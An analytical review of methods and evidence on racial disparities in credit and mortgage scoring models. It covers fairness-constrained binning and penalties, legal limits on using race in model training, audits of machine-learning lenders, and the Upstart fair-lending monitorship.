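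The merger raises some applicants' scores and lowers others'. If debt-to-income were the only feature, the regression would give each bin a log-odds contribution of ln(pᵢ / qᵢ). For Dana, whose ratio is 45%, merging the middle bins lowers this contribution from 0.105 to 0.045, which adds about three and a half points to the score. An applicant at 40% loses about two and a half points, and neither applicant's race affects the calculation.

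The number of ways to merge bins grows from eight with four bins to more than 500 trillion with 50. Pangia and colleagues make the problem manageable by calculating the IV of every possible merged bin in advance, of which there are only 1,275 for 50 original bins. The total IV is then the sum of these values for the bins chosen, and standard integer programming software can maximise it.

### What the cap cost on simulated credit data

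Pangia and colleagues tested the method on SimuCredit, a set of credit records that come from a simulator. The model predicted approval from seven features, including the size of the mortgage, the number of recent credit inquiries and card utilization. Race and gender were not among the inputs. These are the results on the test cases:

| Cap on each feature's race IV | AIR | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 or 4.0 | 0.608 | 0.818 |
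| 3.0 | 0.690 | 0.815 |
| 2.0 | 0.768 | 0.801 |
| 1.0 | 0.852 | 0.788 |
| 0.5 or 0.29 | 0.975 | 0.775 |
| 0.09 | 0.994 | 0.773 |
| No cap, no monotonic constraints | 0.611 | 0.818 |
| No cap, monotonic constraints | 0.624 | 0.830 |

Pangia and colleagues chose the cap of 1.0 because it was the loosest they tried that brought the AIR above 0.8. This looks like a poor choice, because tightening the cap to 0.5 nearly closes the gap and lowers AUC by another 0.013, about as much as the step from 2.0 to 1.0. A lender that aims only for the four-fifths rule of thumb would miss this improvement.

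The chosen model loses 0.030 of AUC relative to the model with the loosest cap, but 0.042 relative to the monotonic model without a cap. A very loose cap should leave the monotonic model unchanged, yet the AUC drops from 0.830 to 0.818, and the paper does not explain why.

These figures are weak evidence about real mortgages, because the trade-off between AIR and AUC depends on how the simulator links race to the other features. That link appears to be very strong. The results changed when the cap fell from 4.0 to 3.0, so at least one feature must have had a race IV above 3. If a feature is normally distributed with the same spread in both groups, its IV is the square of the standardized mean difference, so an IV of 3 puts the group means about 1.7 standard deviations apart. In Gill and colleagues' models, the gap in predicted risk between Black and white borrowers was about 0.6 standard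 deviations.

The method did worse on real data when Pangia and colleagues used it to predict reoffending in COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants. The monotonic model without a cap had an AIR of 0.554 and an AUC of 0.732. A cap of 0.05 raised the AIR to 0.650 and lowered the AUC to 0.704. The tightest cap produced an AIR of only 0.709 and an AUC of 0.590, not far above guessing. The same model had an AIR of 0.837 on the training cases, so much of the improvement in fairness did not carry over to new people.

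### Small signals that add up

The cap applies to each feature separately, so it does not limit what the features together reveal about race. Suppose half of a lender's Black applicants have a short credit history and low card utilization, and the other half have a long history and high utilization. Among white applicants, half have a short history and high utilization, and half have a long history and low utilization. In each racial group, half have a short history and half have high utilization, so both features have a race IV of zero. But the two features together identify every applicant's race.

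An additive scorecard can produce a large gap in approval rates when the same features combine differently in two groups. In this example, a long history and low utilization each add 20 points, and a short history and high utilization each subtract 20. Every Black applicant has one favorable feature and one unfavorable one, so they all score 0. White applicants have either two favorable features or two unfavorable ones, so they score 40 or −40. With a cutoff of 30, the lender approves half of the white applicants and none of the Black applicants. The average score is zero in both groups. When each feature has the same distribution in both groups, an additive model guarantees equal average scores but not equal approval rates.

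A less contrived example gives a similar result. Suppose Black applicants are worse off by an average of 0.3 standard deviations on each of ten features. For bell-shaped features, this is a race IV of 0.09, so all ten pass a cap of 0.10. If the features are otherwise unrelated and the scorecard weights them equally, the groups' average scores differ by 0.95 standard deviations. A cutoff that approves 80% of white applicants would then approve about 46% of Black applicants, for an AIR of 0.57.

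Mortgage data do contain this kind of joint information. Kumar and colleagues cite the legal scholar Talia Gillis, who found that the variables in HMDA data together predict race better than zip code does. Pangia and colleagues suggest that future work bin pairs of features, which would catch the first example but not the second. In practice, a lender has to try several settings of the cap and check the finished model's AIR each time, as Pangia and colleagues did.

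### Penalizing the gap in the whole score

A constraint on the score itself covers everything that the features reveal together. This is the approach of findr, the model that Medina-Olivares and colleagues propose. Its log-odds of default have two parts:

log-odds = (β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₚxₚ) + neural network residual

The part in brackets is an ordinary logistic regression, which a lender can interpret from its coefficients. The neural network adds whatever the regression misses. Without a restriction, the two parts could split the same effect arbitrarily, and the coefficients would mean little. The fitting procedure therefore removes from the network's output anything that a linear combination of the features could reproduce.

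The penalty is based on the Wasserstein distance between the groups' scores. With two groups of equal size, an analyst sorts the scores in each group, pairs them by rank and averages the differences. If three older borrowers have predicted default probabilities of 2%, 4% and 9%, and three younger ones have 3%, 8% and 13%, the differences are 1, 4 and 4 points and the distance is 3 points. In the contrived example above, the average scores are equal but the distance is 40 points, so the penalty would reflect the gap that the separate caps did not detect.

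In their main tests, Medina-Olivares and colleagues measured this distance separately among people who defaulted and people who repaid, then added the two. This allows the groups to have different scores overall if their default rates differ. In all eight public credit datasets they used, the protected characteristic was age, and borrowers aged 25 or under were the sensitive group. The results therefore show how the penalty behaves, but not what trade-off narrowing a racial gap would require.

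| Dataset | AUC, logistic regression, no penalty | AUC, findr, no penalty | AUC, findr, λ = 0.1 | Variation in findr's log-odds from the readable part, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwanese credit cards | 0.722 | 0.774 | 0.774 | 52.7% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 0.669 | 0.850 | 0.849 | 39.9% |
| South German credit | 0.818 | 0.823 | 0.824 | 95.7% |
| Vehicle loans | 0.631 | 0.641 | 0.611 | 80.5% |
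| MyHome loans | 0.615 | 0.616 | 0.611 | 93.5% |
| Thomas loans | 0.589 | 0.597 | 0.600 | 98.1% |
| UK credit | 0.712 | 0.722 | 0.725 | 74.9% |
| PAKDD 2010 | 0.582 | 0.587 | 0.587 | 94.6% |

A light penalty barely lowered AUC on most of the datasets, but a heavy one could lower it sharply. At λ = 1, findr's AUC fell to 0.665 on the Taiwanese card data and 0.513 on the vehicle loan data. On the vehicle loans, a plain neural network did no better than guessing with a penalty of only 0.1.

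To judge these losses, Medina-Olivares and colleagues calculated a frontier that does not depend on the type of model. Starting from an estimate of each borrower's true risk, they searched for the scores closest to those estimates at each level of disparity. If a model is far from this frontier, some of its lost accuracy comes from its own rigidity. On the Taiwanese credit card and Give Me Some Credit datasets, findr was closer to the frontier than logistic regression. No lender should expect to reach the frontier, though, because the search uses each borrower's age group and eventual outcome.

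findr is also less readable than an additive model exactly where it is most useful. On the two datasets where it clearly beat logistic regression, the coefficients account for only about half of the variation in the log-odds, or less. For one feature in the Taiwanese data, moving it in the direction that its coefficient associates with higher risk lowered the full model's predicted risk for 47% of borrowers. A binned additive model like LDA-XGB1 might have recovered much of the accuracy without this problem, but Medina-Olivares and colleagues did not include one in the comparison.

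### Fairer bins on Chicago mortgage applications

The closest test on real mortgage data covers only the binning step. *Auditing Discriminatory Patterns in Mortgage Lending Through Association Rules and Fair Binning* (Rathod, Chande and Nagda, 2026) uses 103,481 HMDA applications from the Chicago area in 2023. Lenders denied 38.6% of the Black applicants and 20.9% of the white applicants, for an adverse impact ratio (AIR) of 0.78.

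Rathod and colleagues divided income into five bins of equal size and measured how far each racial group's share of a bin differed from its share of all applicants. The largest difference was 9.6 percentage points, which is unsurprising because the Black applicants earned $99,000 on average and the white applicants $139,000. They then used an algorithm that moves the bin boundaries to keep every difference below a chosen limit. It found no solution with a limit of 3, 4 or 5 points. It found one at 8 points, but the bins then differed from equal size by 29% on average. For the loan amount, the largest difference fell from 7.7 points to 6.

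This was difficult partly because the algorithm had to satisfy the limit for seven racial groups at once while keeping five bins, each covering an unbroken range of incomes. If a group's share falls steadily as income rises, the lowest bin will contain too many members of that group unless the bin is very wide. LDA-XGB1 does not have this problem because it can keep merging bins until a feature has only one and drops out of the model. The fairer income bins also remained badly skewed by sex, with the largest difference falling from 25 points to 21.

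Rathod and colleagues then searched both versions of the data for common patterns that predict denial and found the same three in each, all involving a high debt-to-income ratio. This was a weak test, because the bins for that ratio had not changed and the search ignored any pattern that covered less than 10% of applications. The researchers also did not fit a scoring model to the new bins. The useful finding is that a tight limit on the racial make-up of income bins may be impossible to meet on real mortgage data.

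### Using race to build the model but not to score applicants

Both LDA-XGB1 and findr require the group membership of past borrowers, but not of new applicants. It is disputed whether this distinction is enough for a lender to avoid disparate treatment.

The simplest argument for allowing race in training is that the scorecard applies the same formula to everyone. A scorecard with merged bins always treats applicants with identical risk factors the same way. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) uses this as the test for disparate treatment in lending. *On the Legal Compatibility of Fairness Definitions* (2019) adds that disparate treatment depends on discriminatory intent, which an algorithm cannot have, so disparate treatment should not be equated with the presence of a protected variable in the code.

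Kumar and colleagues considered the question unsettled in 2022 but saw a way to proceed lawfully. They relied on the legal scholar Pauline Kim, who considers it lawful to remove bias from a process and distinguishes this from methods that resemble a quota. LDA-XGB1 could count as either, because merging bins that reveal race looks like removing bias, while adjusting the cap until the AIR passes 0.8 looks more like working towards a quota.

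The opposing argument is that a model can reconstruct race from other features and then act on it. Lohaus and colleagues tested this with neural networks that classified photographs of celebrities, under a penalty for unequal results between groups. In 71 of 72 experiments, each with a different pair of target and protected characteristic, a stronger penalty tended to make the protected characteristic easier to recover from the network's internal state. In one case, a simple classifier recovered gender with 98% accuracy. The team then built a network that explicitly predicted gender and adjusted its score accordingly, and on some tasks its decisions closely matched those of the penalised networks. They concluded that the penalised networks were also treating people differently by gender, and that this would probably be unlawful in many settings.

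This evidence seems more worrying for findr than for LDA-XGB1. findr contains a neural network and its penalty acts directly on the scores, so it could learn to adjust them in the same way, although a loan application reveals race much less clearly than a photograph reveals gender. In LDA-XGB1, race affects only which bins the optimiser merges, and the regression that assigns the points never uses it. Using race this way can therefore remove distinctions between applicants but not create a new one that favours a group.

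Even so, a neutral rule can be unlawful if the motive for adopting it was racial. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had done much better than Black candidates. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, since the city lacked a "strong basis in evidence" that using the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) cites the case as an example of conflict between the two prohibitions. By analogy, a lender would be safer if it could document that its original model was open to a disparate impact claim before it used race to fit a new one.

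Ho and Xiang (2020), in *Affirmative Algorithms*, are more pessimistic. They argue that fairness methods in machine learning are incompatible with one line of constitutional cases, which bars numerical weights for race whatever the purpose. They see a stronger legal basis in cases on government contracting, which allow explicit racial remedies in proportion to an institution's own past discrimination. To justify a model this way, a lender would have to prove that it had discriminated, which few would want to do.

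Most lenders avoid the issue by withholding data on race from the people who build their models. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, vendors and regulators. At many institutions, only a separate compliance team could see the demographic data. One engineer said modellers were told to change a model but couldn't see the test results that led to the request. Another institution let its modellers use an automatic bias estimator but limited the number of runs, because its lawyers feared that 150 runs would amount to indirect access to the demographic data. A third used demographic data only to compare models after training, which its lawyers were comfortable with.

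Black and colleagues reject the view that lenders must exclude protected characteristics from all of model development, and they report that this view pushes lenders towards less effective methods. LDA-XGB1 might suit lenders who hold this view better than a penalty would, since a compliance team could choose the bins and pass only the boundaries to the modellers. The modellers would then not see the protected data, though the team would still be choosing the bins for the same reason.

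The CFPB's 2026 changes to Regulation B make that reason more important. The new official comment, reproduced by the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), still prohibits neutral criteria that serve as proxies for protected characteristics if they are "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" on that basis. The word "advantaging" could cover a model that a lender adjusted to approve more Black applicants. The lender could reply that a merged bin is the opposite of a proxy because it is meant to reveal less about race. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell, the CFPB has indicated that lenders may still look for proxies and monitor outcomes by group. A lender can therefore measure the gap with some confidence, but using race to fit a model that narrows it carries more legal risk.

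## What more accurate models did to racial gaps in real loans

A lender might also replace its scoring model with a more accurate one without adding fairness constraints. Better predictions help applicants whom the old model wrongly rated as risky and hurt those whom it wrongly rated as safe. Whether the racial gap narrows or widens depends on the racial makeup of these two groups.

### Who gains when mortgage lenders adopt machine learning

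The best-known study of this question, *Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022), matched HMDA records, which include race, to servicing records, which show whether borrowers kept paying. The researchers could therefore predict repayment, whereas the studies that use only public HMDA data predict lenders' decisions. Their sample covered close to ten million mortgages made between 2009 and 2013, and they counted a loan as a default if the borrower fell 90 days behind within three years.

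Fuster and colleagues compared logistic regression with more flexible models, mainly a random forest, which averages many decision trees grown on random parts of the data. A borrower gained if the flexible model predicted a lower risk of default than the regression did. Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely to gain than white and Asian borrowers. The researchers then simulated a market in which lenders set interest rates from the predictions, and found that the flexible model widened the differences in rates both between racial groups and within them. Approvals changed much less, with lenders approving slightly more applicants and the racial gap in approvals narrowing slightly.

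A flexible model can widen a racial gap without inferring anyone's race. Suppose a lender sorts borrowers into three equal bands, and 1% of the strong band default, 2% of the middle band and 9% of the weak band. The best straight line through these rates predicts 0%, 4% and 8%. A flexible model predicts the true rates, which lowers the predicted default rate by two points for the middle band and raises it by one point for each of the other two. If white borrowers are mostly in the middle band and Black borrowers mostly in the weak one, the flexible model widens the racial gap in predicted default.

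The other possibility is that the model reconstructs race from permitted features, which Fuster and colleagues call triangulation. A random forest can penalize a specific combination of features that reveals race, such as credit history and card utilization in the earlier example, whereas an additive scorecard scores each feature separately.

To separate the two effects, Fuster and colleagues also fitted the models with race as an input. When both models have each borrower's race, neither gains anything by inferring it, so any remaining advantage of the random forest over the regression must come from flexibility. They attributed most of the change in interest rates to flexibility. This should reassure a lender worried about disparate treatment more than one worried about disparate impact, because a plaintiff in a disparate impact case doesn't have to show that the model inferred race.

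### A lender that earned less on loans to Black borrowers

The second study, *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025), audits 79,251 three-year personal loans that a large US fintech platform made in 2019. The platform already used machine learning, automated both approval and pricing, and gave the researchers every feature its risk model used. It had estimated borrowers' race from their names and addresses, and their sex from their first names.

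Coots and colleagues used a profit-based test that goes back to the economist Gary Becker. If a lender prices risk accurately and competes for customers, loans to every group should earn about the same return. A higher return from one group suggests that the lender overcharged that group relative to its risk.

Suppose a lender makes 100 one-year loans of $1,000 at 20% interest, and ten borrowers repay nothing. The other 90 repay $108,000 in total, so the lender earns 8%. If 12 of 100 borrowers in another group repay nothing on the same terms, the lender collects $105,600 and earns 5.6%. It would have to charge the second group about 22.7% to earn 8%, so by the logic of the test, it undercharged that group at 20%.

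Real borrowers repay monthly, so Coots and colleagues calculated the internal rate of return, the annual discount rate at which the repayments are worth exactly the amount lent.

| Group | Default rate | Average interest rate (APR) | Annual return to the lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 13.4% | 20.2% | 7.7% |
| Hispanic | 12.4% | 20.3% | 8.3–8.8% |
| White | 10.7% | 19.4% | 8.3–8.8% |
| Asian | 10.6% | 19.1% | 8.3–8.8% |
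| Men | 11.8% | 19.7% | 8.3% |
| Women | 10.5% | 19.6% | 9.1% |

Relative to risk, the platform favoured Black borrowers over Hispanic borrowers and men over women. Black borrowers paid slightly less than Hispanic borrowers although they defaulted more often, and women paid almost the same as men although they defaulted less often.

A default rate alone would not support this conclusion. A lender that correctly approves everyone with a risk below 10% will still see a higher default rate in a group whose approved members are mostly at 9% than in one whose approved members are mostly at 2%. Economists call this the problem of inframarginality. The profit test avoids it if the lender wants the same return from everyone, but this platform wanted higher returns on riskier loans. Its targets for Black borrowers and men were among the highest, so the result is harder to explain away.

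Coots and colleagues also considered whether the gaps in returns arose because these groups were better at shopping around. They estimated what returns would have been if every approved applicant had accepted the first offer, and the gaps remained.

The most likely cause is miscalibration. The platform withheld its risk score, so the researchers trained their own boosted trees on the same features, without race or sex. This model underestimated the risk of Black borrowers and slightly overestimated the risk of women. The platform also seems to have underestimated the risk of Black borrowers, since they defaulted more often than white borrowers who paid the same interest rate.

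Adding race and sex to the model corrected the errors. It would have lowered Black applicants' approval rate by about 3 percentage points, raised their average interest rate by 0.8 points, and raised women's approval rate by about 1.5 points. A lender that compared only AUCs would have missed these effects, because the AUC rose only from 0.665 to 0.667.

Fair lending law forbids that correction as disparate treatment. Coots and colleagues argue that leaving the errors in place could also be unlawful, as disparate impact, although the CFPB's 2026 changes to Regulation B weaken that argument. Lenders could look for permitted features, such as access to help from family, that explain the remaining differences in risk, but nobody knows which features would work or whether lenders could collect them.

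On this platform, the ban on race as an input kept a more accurate model from treating Black applicants more harshly, which is the protection the ban is usually seen as providing.

This part of the audit seems to carry over to mortgages. *Measuring Fairness in the U.S. Mortgage Market* (Elzayn, Freyaldenhoven and colleagues, 2025) trained monotonic boosted trees on mortgages from 2014, using credit score, loan-to-value ratio, debt-to-income ratio and other features but not race. On loans from 2017, the model substantially underestimated Black borrowers' risk relative to white borrowers'. The size of the profit gap may not carry over, though. A three-year personal loan has no collateral, whereas a mortgage lender can recover money from the house and may lose years of interest if the borrower refinances.

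### Why the fairness criteria conflict

Coots and colleagues' correction would improve calibration and widen the gap in approvals. Such conflicts are common when default rates differ between groups.

Suppose two groups each have 200 applicants. In group A, 20 would default, and in group B, 60 would. The table compares three possible models, treating approval and denial as a two-level rating. Each cell gives the figure for A, then B.

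| Model | Approved | Repayers denied | Defaulters approved | Default rate among approved | Default rate among denied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 90% / 50% | 5% / 32% | 45% / 8% | 5% / 5% | 55% / 55% |
| Equal error rates | 83% / 69% | 10% / 10% | 20% / 20% | 2.4% / 8.7% | 47% / 77% |
| Equal approval rates | 80% / 80% | 13% / 6% | 20% / 47% | 2.5% / 17.5% | 40% / 80% |

A rating from the first model means the same risk in both groups, but the model denies a third of the applicants in B who would repay. The second model makes mistakes at the same rate in both groups, but an approved applicant from B is more than three times as likely to default as one from the other group. The third model approves the same share of each group, including nearly half of the applicants in B who would default.

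Better choices of numbers would not help. Let d be a group's default rate, r the share of its repayers that the lender approves, and s the share of its defaulters that the lender approves. Then:

Approval rate = (1 − d)r + ds = r − d(r − s)

If a model approves the same share of repayers (r) and the same share of defaulters (s) in both groups, but the groups' default rates (d) differ, the approval rates can match only if r = s, meaning the model does not distinguish repayers from defaulters. The default rate among approved applicants, which is ds divided by the approval rate, is higher in the group with the higher d unless s is zero. Similarly, the default rates among denied applicants can match only if r is 1. A model can therefore combine equal error rates with calibration only if it predicts perfectly, and even then it will approve a smaller share of applicants in the group with the higher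 default rate.

That leaves calibration and equal approval rates. A group's overall default rate is the average of the default rates among its approved and denied members, weighted by the share of the group in each category. If two groups had the same approval rate and the same default rates among approved and denied members, their overall default rates would also be the same.

Among the 39.3 million US mortgages from 2004 to 2021 that Elzayn and colleagues studied, 8.3% of Black borrowers and 2.3% of white borrowers fell at least 90 days behind within two years. If a lender had equal error rates for both groups and its applicants defaulted at these rates, its approval gap would be at most 6 percentage points by the formula above. The actual gap for home purchase loans in 2019 was 13 points. The comparison is rough because the default rates come from approved loans, and default rates may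 differ more among denied applicants.

The criteria also give conflicting results for actual mortgage decisions. Elzayn and colleagues identified people who had sent nearly identical applications to more than one lender. Among those who got a loan and repaid it, Black applicants were 6 percentage points less likely than white applicants to have had every application approved. Among those who defaulted, about 15% of each group had had every application approved. By this measure, lenders were too strict with creditworthy Black applicants.

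A different test of the same data suggests instead that lenders were slightly more lenient towards Black applicants. If one lender approves an applicant and another turns down the same application, that person is probably close to the cutoff. If lenders applied one standard to everyone, such borrowers should default equally often regardless of race, but the Black borrowers defaulted more often. Elzayn and colleagues suggest that miscalibrated risk models or programmes to increase minority lending could explain this. They also show that a lender with a single risk cutoff would pass this second test and generally fail the first, so unequal error rates alone do not prove that lenders held Black applicants to a higher standard.

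### Nobody knows whether denied applicants would have repaid

Fuster and colleagues had default data only for mortgages that lenders had made. This can distort a model if underwriters used information missing from the data. Suppose underwriters approved people with low credit scores only when those people had very secure jobs. The approved borrowers with low scores would then repay unusually well, and a model trained without data on job security would underestimate the default risk of most low-score applicants the underwriters had turned down.

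The fintech audit is less affected by this problem, because no underwriter made the decisions and the researchers had all the features. But only 14.7% of approved applicants in the platform's data for 2021 to 2023 accepted a loan, and they may have differed from those who declined. The predicted fall in Black approvals also comes from a model trained on people who got loans. A profit test cannot detect a lender that rejects creditworthy Black applicants at random and prices the rest fairly, because rejected applicants produce no returns.

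As a partial substitute for the missing mortgage outcomes of denied applicants, Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, used credit reports to check whether these applicants fell 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home equity line within two years. More than 90% of applicants had at least one loan on file. Card payments are an imperfect guide to mortgage payments, but among approved applicants, card default and mortgage default were strongly related.

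Their other method used the timing of bank examinations under the Community Reinvestment Act, which encourages banks to lend throughout their local areas. Banks approve more mortgages just before an examination. The extra borrowers resemble applicants the banks would normally have narrowly rejected, so their repayment records show how risky such applicants are.

Elzayn and colleagues match multiple applications from the same person, which also provides information about denied applicants, since some of them got a loan elsewhere. They estimate that more than 92% of their matches each represent a single person. However, the method cannot include people whom every lender turned down, and lenders know least about those applicants.

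### Thin credit files

A thin credit file contains few accounts or a short history, so a scoring model has little data to use. Blattner and Nelson measured the effect using credit reports on 50 million consumers. Among mortgage applicants, the AUC of a widely used credit score was 7% lower for minorities than for others, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter than for everyone else.

They then tested whether better modelling could fix this, using logistic regression, random forests and boosted trees on up to 219 features of the credit file. Neither training a separate model for each group nor giving minority borrowers more weight did much to reduce the gap in accuracy. Differences in the credit files, including their length, variety and past defaults, explained about half of the gap.

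An imprecise score hurts good applicants who need to stand out. Blattner and Nelson modelled a lender that treats the score as a noisy measure of true risk. With bell-shaped distributions and no other information, such a lender's best estimate is:

Estimate = w × score + (1 − w) × group average, where w = variance of true risk ÷ (variance of true risk + variance of noise)

Suppose true risk has a standard deviation of 1 and the noise has one of 0.5. Then w is 0.8, and the lender rates an applicant who scores 2 units safer than average as 1.6 units safer. Blattner and Nelson estimated that the noise is 2.2 times as large for minority applicants. That lowers w to 0.45, so the same score earns an estimate of only 0.9. With a cutoff at 1.2, the lender approves the first applicant and denies the second. (If the cutoff were well below the average, noise would instead help some bad risks get through.)

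Noise could also explain the miscalibration in the fintech audit. When applicants' files are uninformative, a race-blind model estimates their risk as closer to the average for all applicants. If Black applicants default more often than average, the model then underestimates their risk as a group, even though it overestimates the risk of the safest among them. Blattner and Nelson's simulations produced miscalibration from noise alone when the groups' true risks differed. Coots and colleagues could not identify the cause on their platform, so noise remains a hypothesis.

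Studies disagree about how well credit scores are calibrated for mortgage applicants. Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Access in the United States*, linked credit reports to census and tax records. Among people aged 35 to 42 with a score of 650, 61% of Black people and 47% of white people fell seriously behind on some bill or loan within four years. Yet Black people also had lower scores than white people with the same later repayment record, so two fairness tests again gave opposite results. Bakker and colleagues note that a 2024 version of Blattner and Nelson's study found no miscalibration among mortgage applicants, though the 2021 version reported some. Elzayn and colleagues found miscalibration at every credit score using actual mortgage defaults, which are more direct evidence for borrowers who got loans.

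Thin credit files may be another reason why Black and Hispanic borrowers gained less in Fuster and colleagues' results, because a flexible model can find only patterns that the data contain. The study's mortgage records also reduced each credit history to a single score, so a lender with the full files might get different results.

### How much of the trade-off is avoidable

A lender cannot mathematically meet all three criteria exactly, but the size of the gaps depends on how well it can predict default. Some researchers think better prediction would help minority borrowers. Albanesi and Vamossy (2024), in *Credit Scores*, compared a machine learning model with a widely used credit score. Their model was more accurate for young, low-income and minority borrowers because it handled poor data better, and it improved these groups' standing.

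This result need not contradict those of Fuster and colleagues or Blattner and Nelson, because the studies made different comparisons. Albanesi and Vamossy compared their model with a commercial credit score, while Fuster and colleagues compared theirs with a regression fitted to the same mortgage records. Blattner and Nelson asked whether better models would close the gap in accuracy between groups, which can persist even as accuracy improves for everyone. Because Albanesi and Vamossy studied consumer credit in general, Fuster and colleagues' less optimistic result deserves more weight for mortgages.

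Blattner and Nelson estimated that the gap in mortgage approval rates would shrink by up to half if credit scores were equally precise for all groups. Nearly half of the extra approvals for minority applicants would go to people whom lenders should already have wanted to approve. In those cases fairness and accuracy improve together, but the lender needs better data, which a new algorithm alone will not supply.

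If a model learns from past lending decisions, removing the bias in those decisions need not make its predictions of repayment any worse. *De-Biasing Models of Biased Decisions* found that such bias can be reduced in models of mortgage applications, with some important caveats. This does not help with a model trained on defaults, as in Fuster and colleagues' study, or with racial differences in income and savings.

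Nor does the conflict between the criteria prevent lenders from searching for equally accurate models with smaller gaps.

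## The Upstart review and the search for a less discriminatory model

The most detailed public record of such a search concerns Upstart, an online platform that scores personal loan applicants for banks and investors. Its machine learning model uses some unusual features, including where applicants went to college. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that lenders such as Upstart charged people who had attended historically Black and Hispanic-serving colleges more than otherwise similar applicants. Upstart disputed this, and five senators wrote to the company.

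In December 2020 Upstart, the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, agreed to let the law firm Relman Colfax test the model as an independent monitor. The agreement, which the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2020) published, was to run for two years from the monitor's first periodic report. Relman Colfax published four reports, beginning with *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2021).

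Before the testing began, Upstart stopped grouping colleges by their students' average SAT and ACT scores and grouped them by graduates' incomes instead. If at least 80% of a college's students belong to one minority group, the revised model compares it only with other such colleges. When its graduates earn 10% more than the average for these colleges, the model treats it like any other college whose graduates earn 10% above average. The monitor tested only the revised model, so the reports cannot show whether the original complaint was right.

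### How the monitor measured the gap

Upstart's model predicts each applicant's chances of defaulting and of repaying early, sets an interest rate from those predictions, and then denies the application if the rate exceeds every eligible lender's maximum. To isolate the model's effect, the monitor gave every applicant the same loan amount and term, and left out people whom no partner bank would have considered.

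Upstart did not have applicants' race, so it estimated the probability that each applicant belonged to each racial group from their surname and address. Someone with a 50% chance of being Black and a 50% chance of being white counted as half a person in each group.

The monitor looked for alternatives whenever the AIR was below 0.90, a stricter threshold than the four-fifths rule. Relman Colfax's second report (2021) defends this on the grounds that a lender can change an automated model and predict the effects fairly precisely, which an employer usually cannot do with a hiring test. The monitor did not investigate every small gap, because a lender that refused to worsen any gap would have to reject some models that greatly narrow a larger one. For example, an alternative model might raise the AIR for Black applicants from 0.68 to 0.88 but lower the AIR for women from 0.99 to 0.98.

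The monitor did not adjust for creditworthiness. Adjusting for it would mean assuming that the lender's measure has no fairer substitute, but the search is meant to find out whether one exists.

In the first quarter of 2021, only Black applicants had an AIR below 0.90. Women were slightly less likely than men to be approved. Hispanic applicants were more likely than white applicants to be approved that quarter, but slightly less likely by early 2022. The public reports omit the ratios themselves. Gaps in interest rates were all below the monitor's threshold of 0.30 standard deviations. Upstart and the two organisations later announced that the monitor had found no pricing disparities (Upstart, 2024), which slightly overstates the finding that any gaps were below the threshold.

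The monitor stressed that the approval gap did not prove a violation and that it often finds such gaps in other lenders' models. Upstart replied that the gap is "an industry-wide challenge driven by decades of racial inequities" (National Mortgage News, *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*).

### Why equally accurate models can have different gaps

Accuracy depends on how many mistakes a model makes, and the racial gap depends partly on who bears them. Suppose 200 Black and 800 white people apply for loans, and 160 of the Black applicants and 700 of the white applicants would repay. Two models each make 100 mistakes:

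| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Repayers denied, Black / white | 30 / 30 | 15 / 45 |
| Defaulters approved, Black / white | 5 / 35 | 10 / 30 |
| Black applicants approved | 135 (67.5%) | 155 (77.5%) |
| White applicants approved | 705 (88.1%) | 685 (85.6%) |
| AIR | 0.77 | 0.91 |

Both models are 90% accurate and approve 840 people. A lender that looked only at accuracy would have no reason to prefer either, and might use Model A without learning that Model B existed. Model B denies 15 more white applicants who would have repaid, so it is not better for everyone.

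Researchers call this model multiplicity, and it exists because credit features overlap. If the length of someone's credit history and the number of their accounts predict default about equally well, a model can rely on either, and one of them may differ more between racial groups. Which one the model uses often depends on chance, since most training procedures involve random choices, such as which loans to train on. A model that predicted perfectly would have no equally accurate alternative, so multiplicity should shrink as prediction improves.

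In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2026) measured how much models vary when only these random choices change. They used three public datasets, including New York mortgage applications from 2017, and three types of model. For each combination, they repeatedly drew a sample of 3,000 people and trained 5,000 models on random parts of it. The gap in favourable outcomes between white people and everyone else often varied by about 20 percentage points between the best and worst models, while accuracy usually varied by less than five points. The main exception was random forests on the mortgage data, where choosing the model with the smallest gap could lower accuracy by about 5%.

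A large lender should expect less variation than this because it would train on hundreds of thousands of loans. With more data, retraining tends to produce nearly the same model each time.

### The search and what it found

A search for a less discriminatory alternative (LDA) has five steps:

1. Train many candidate models by varying the features, the settings or the random choices. Fairness constraints can also produce candidates.
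2. Decide how much worse than the current model a candidate may perform.
3. Discard candidates that perform worse than that, or that create a new gap for another group.
4. Choose the remaining candidate with the smallest disparity.
5. Measure its disparity and performance again on people whose data played no part in the earlier steps.

Relman Colfax and its technical consultants generated candidate models by trying many combinations of Upstart's features with an optimisation algorithm, and by tuning the training settings. Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues (2025), in *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, recommend starting with different types of model instead. They call this a horizontal search, as opposed to a vertical search through the settings of one type, and they tried it on 2021 HMDA data. A horizontal search suits a lender with few resources because it needs only a handful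 of candidates. But Hays and colleagues found variation within each type, which suggests that one model per type is a poor sample.

Most of the candidates for Upstart were too inaccurate or did not narrow the gap. Relman Colfax's third report (2022) concentrates on two that did better, which it calls Model 2 and Model 4. The comparisons are with Upstart's existing model:

| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
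| Increase in prediction error | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| AIR for Black applicants | Higher | At least 0.90 |
| Loans that applicants accept | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Lenders' expected profit | −3.6% | −12.2% |
| Lenders' annual return | −0.45 percentage points | −1.27 percentage points |
| Prediction of default alone | About the same | Misses more defaulters, wrongly flags fewer repayers |

The error measure is Upstart's own and covers both default and early repayment. The report does not give the existing model's error, so an outsider can't tell whether 4.8 points is a large or small share of it.

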